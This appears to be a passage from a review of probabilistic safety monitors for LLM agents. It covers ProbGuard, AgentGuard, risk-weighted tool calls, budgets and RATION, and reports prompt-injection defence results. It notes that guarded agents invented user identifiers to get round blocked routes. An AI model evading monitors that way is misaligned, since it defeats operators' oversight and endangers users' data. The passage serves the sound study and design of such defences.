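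The household models need more runs because their guarantee is stronger. It has to account for how small errors in the transition probabilities can grow into large errors in the failure probability. Suppose that at each step a car has a nine-in-a-million chance of reaching a safe end and a one-in-a-million chance of a violation, and otherwise stays in the same state. Its failure probability is 10%. If the chance of a violation is really two in a million, the failure probability is 2/11, or about 18%. The driving models contain many such slow transitions, so the stronger guarantee would need an impractical number of runs. Wang and colleagues therefore settled for a weaker guarantee for those models, which covers only the property that the monitor checks.

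Both guarantees cover only the error from a limited sample. They assume that future runs follow the same probabilities as the recorded ones. A new language model, a changed prompt, an additional tool or a different task can alter those probabilities, and more recordings of the old agent wouldn't correct for the change. ProbGuard also doesn't update its model during use.

A coarse set of states can also cause errors, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent forgets the stove in 5% of runs when it fetches a parcel and in 45% when it carries in groceries. If the errands are equally common and the state doesn't record which one the agent is on, the model estimates 25% for both, however many runs it learns from. Requiring a safety probability of at least 0.9 then triggers a warning on both errands, while requiring only 0.7 triggers no warning on either.

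A monitor can make its own data outdated, because its interventions change what the agent does next. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that recordings made without a guard don't necessarily reveal how safe or useful the agent will be with one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in a test on customer-service tasks. The guard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the guard blocked one route, the agents tried others, such as inventing user identifiers.

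Ray's solution is to model the guard's interventions as actions that affect the next state, which leads to a constrained MDP. To learn the transition probabilities, an engineer would then also need recordings with the guard switched on.

### Learning an MDP while the agent runs

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes to keep learning the model while the agent is in use. The developer defines the states and actions by hand and adds code that logs each tool call and its result. The program uses these logs to update the transition probabilities of an MDP, and regularly checks the MDP with Storm. If a value computed by Storm crosses a limit, the program can alert a person or respond automatically.

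Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs. The model checker can compute the highest probability of a successful fix or the lowest expected number of steps until the agent finishes. A very high number of steps suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop. The model can also include rewards, such as 3 for a newly passed test and −5 for a change that breaks something. These rewards measure progress, but an engineer could add risk weights in the same way.

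An MDP doesn't specify which action the agent chooses, so the highest probability of success is that of the best possible policy, which the agent may not follow. Suppose a careful repair succeeds 80% of the time and a hasty one 10%, and the agent chooses the hasty one in nine cases out of ten. The highest probability of success is 80%, but the agent's success rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80% = 17%. To predict the agent's behaviour, the program also has to learn how often the agent chooses each action and use those frequencies as the policy.

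The only evidence for AgentGuard is a working prototype. Koohestani connected AgentGuard to RepairAgent but reports no measurements of whether the prototype prevents failures. Koohestani also expects repeated checks of complex models to cause substantial delays.

Such probabilistic methods are rare in this field. In a review of 38 studies related to specifying, checking and enforcing safety in language-model agents' plans, Dantas and colleagues found only one, ProbGuard, that uses a probabilistic model. Thirteen use temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for ProbGuard's early warnings as "very low", partly because it comes from a single study. Their count is rough because a repeat search in September 2026 found ten relevant papers that the original search in May had missed, including AgentGuard.

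### What risk weights for tool calls would add

ProbGuard uses a single unsafe label, so it treats all accidents as equally bad. Risk weights could distinguish them, as in the following example with invented numbers. An office agent can read files, send emails and delete records. Each weight is the chance of an accident multiplied by its cost in dollars.

| Tool call | Situation | Chance of a mishap | Cost | Risk weight |
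|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Any | 0% | – | 0 |
| Send an email | Agent has read a confidential file | 2% | $5,000 | 100 |
| Delete records | Backup exists | 5% | $200 | 10 |
| Delete records | No backup | 5% | $10,000 | 500 |

Suppose one plan is to read a confidential file and send three emails, and another is to delete two sets of records that have backups. The chance of at least one mishap is 5.9% for the emails and 9.75% for the deletions, so a monitor with a single unsafe label would rate the deletions more dangerous. With risk weights, the emails have an expected accumulated risk of 300 and the deletions 20.

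An MDP with these weights can also be used to compare actions. If the records have no backup, deleting them carries a risk of 500, and making a backup first lowers that to 10. ProbGuard's Markov chain doesn't contain separate actions, so it can raise an alarm but can't be used to tell which tool call would be safer.

To use such weights, someone has to put a leaked file and a lost database on a common scale and estimate small probabilities. If 2% of emails cause a leak, a sample of 30 emails has a 55% chance of containing no leak, and the estimated weight would then be zero.

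The states must also record what makes a call dangerous. If they don't record whether the agent has read a confidential file, every email gets the same average weight, which is too high for harmless emails and too low for risky ones. Similarly, they must record whether the agent has deleted the backup, so that deleting the original records afterward gets a higher weight.

Finally, adding the weights gives the expected cost only if each leak does further damage. If only the first leak does damage, 50 emails sent after reading the file have an expected cost of about $3,180, but their weights add up to 5,000. The model then needs a flag that records whether a leak has already happened, as in the planetary missions.

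### Scores and budgets in 2026

Several systems from 2026 score tool calls. *CASEL* (2026) multiplies the estimated probability of failure by a score for the consequences, much like the table above. *STARS* (2026) separates what a tool can do from how dangerous its use is for the current request. For example, an email tool has the same capability whether it sends a lunch invitation or a customer list, but sending the customer list is more dangerous.

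*FinHarness* (2026), a safety system for financial agents, computes several warning signals for each call and uses the highest one instead of their sum. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but two independent warnings score no higher than the stronger one alone.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) assigns each tool a weight, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible actions such as bank transfers. The paper explains that scoring an agent by summing the weights of all the tools it can use can mislead, because 40 harmless reading tools add 20 points, while three tools for irreversible actions add only 15. It therefore replaces the sum with a bounded score.

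Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, come closest to measuring accumulated risk. They model the agent's work as an MDP whose state includes the total cost so far, and score each tool call with fixed rules and a language model. Before each call, their system samples possible outcomes and averages the worst ones, giving the most weight to the highest costs. It allows the call if the result fits within what remains of the task's budget. Otherwise, it rejects the call and tries another. If several attempts fail, it ends the task with a safe reply.

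They tested the system against prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the agent malicious instructions, either directly in the prompt or hidden in material it reads. Across four language models, the system reduced the average success rate from 77% to 45% for direct attacks and from 49% to 30% for hidden ones. The agents performed about as well as before on tasks without an attack.

When the team replaced the tail measure with an ordinary average, direct attacks succeeded 79% of the time, about as often as without a defence. The average is never higher than the tail measure, so with the same budget the system lets more calls through. A fair comparison would use a tighter budget for the average, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that tail measures are better.

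The budget check also covers only the next call. In the office example, reading a confidential file adds no risk itself but makes every later email more dangerous. The check misses this added risk, which the backward recursion would include.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) keeps separate counts rather than using a common scale. In one example, malicious instructions cause an agent to restart a service repeatedly. The rules allow each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

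RATION takes some limits from the user's request, such as a maximum of three emails, and blocks any call that would exceed them. It also counts the agent's tool calls, the calls that change data or contact third parties, and the tokens the agent uses. Each count has a threshold that 95% of harmless past runs of similar tasks stayed within. If a run exceeds a threshold, RATION prompts the agent to reconsider and then raises that threshold by half. After three increases, the threshold is more than three times its original value, so it doesn't work as a fixed budget.

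On the hardest of four benchmarks, RATION reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%, and on the others to 1.4% or less. Du and colleagues added the rules one at a time on a benchmark called AgentDyn:

| Rules | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Limits on single calls, from the request | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| Also limits on totals, from the request | 9.1% | 63.0% |
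| Also a list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Also thresholds from past runs | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Limits on totals therefore helped even after the system had checked each call separately. The thresholds from past runs stopped most of the remaining attacks but also reduced the number of completed tasks. In a test with telecom tasks, they did not change the attack success rate. These counts measure activity more than harm, because a call that adds a calendar entry counts as much as one that deletes a database.

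Many of these systems rely on detectors that can fail together. Two filters that each miss 5% of leaks will both miss 0.25% of leaks if their errors are independent, but up to 5% if they have the same blind spots. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute upper limits on the probability of breaking a rule, and these limits hold however the errors are related. In their tests, this method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier ones.
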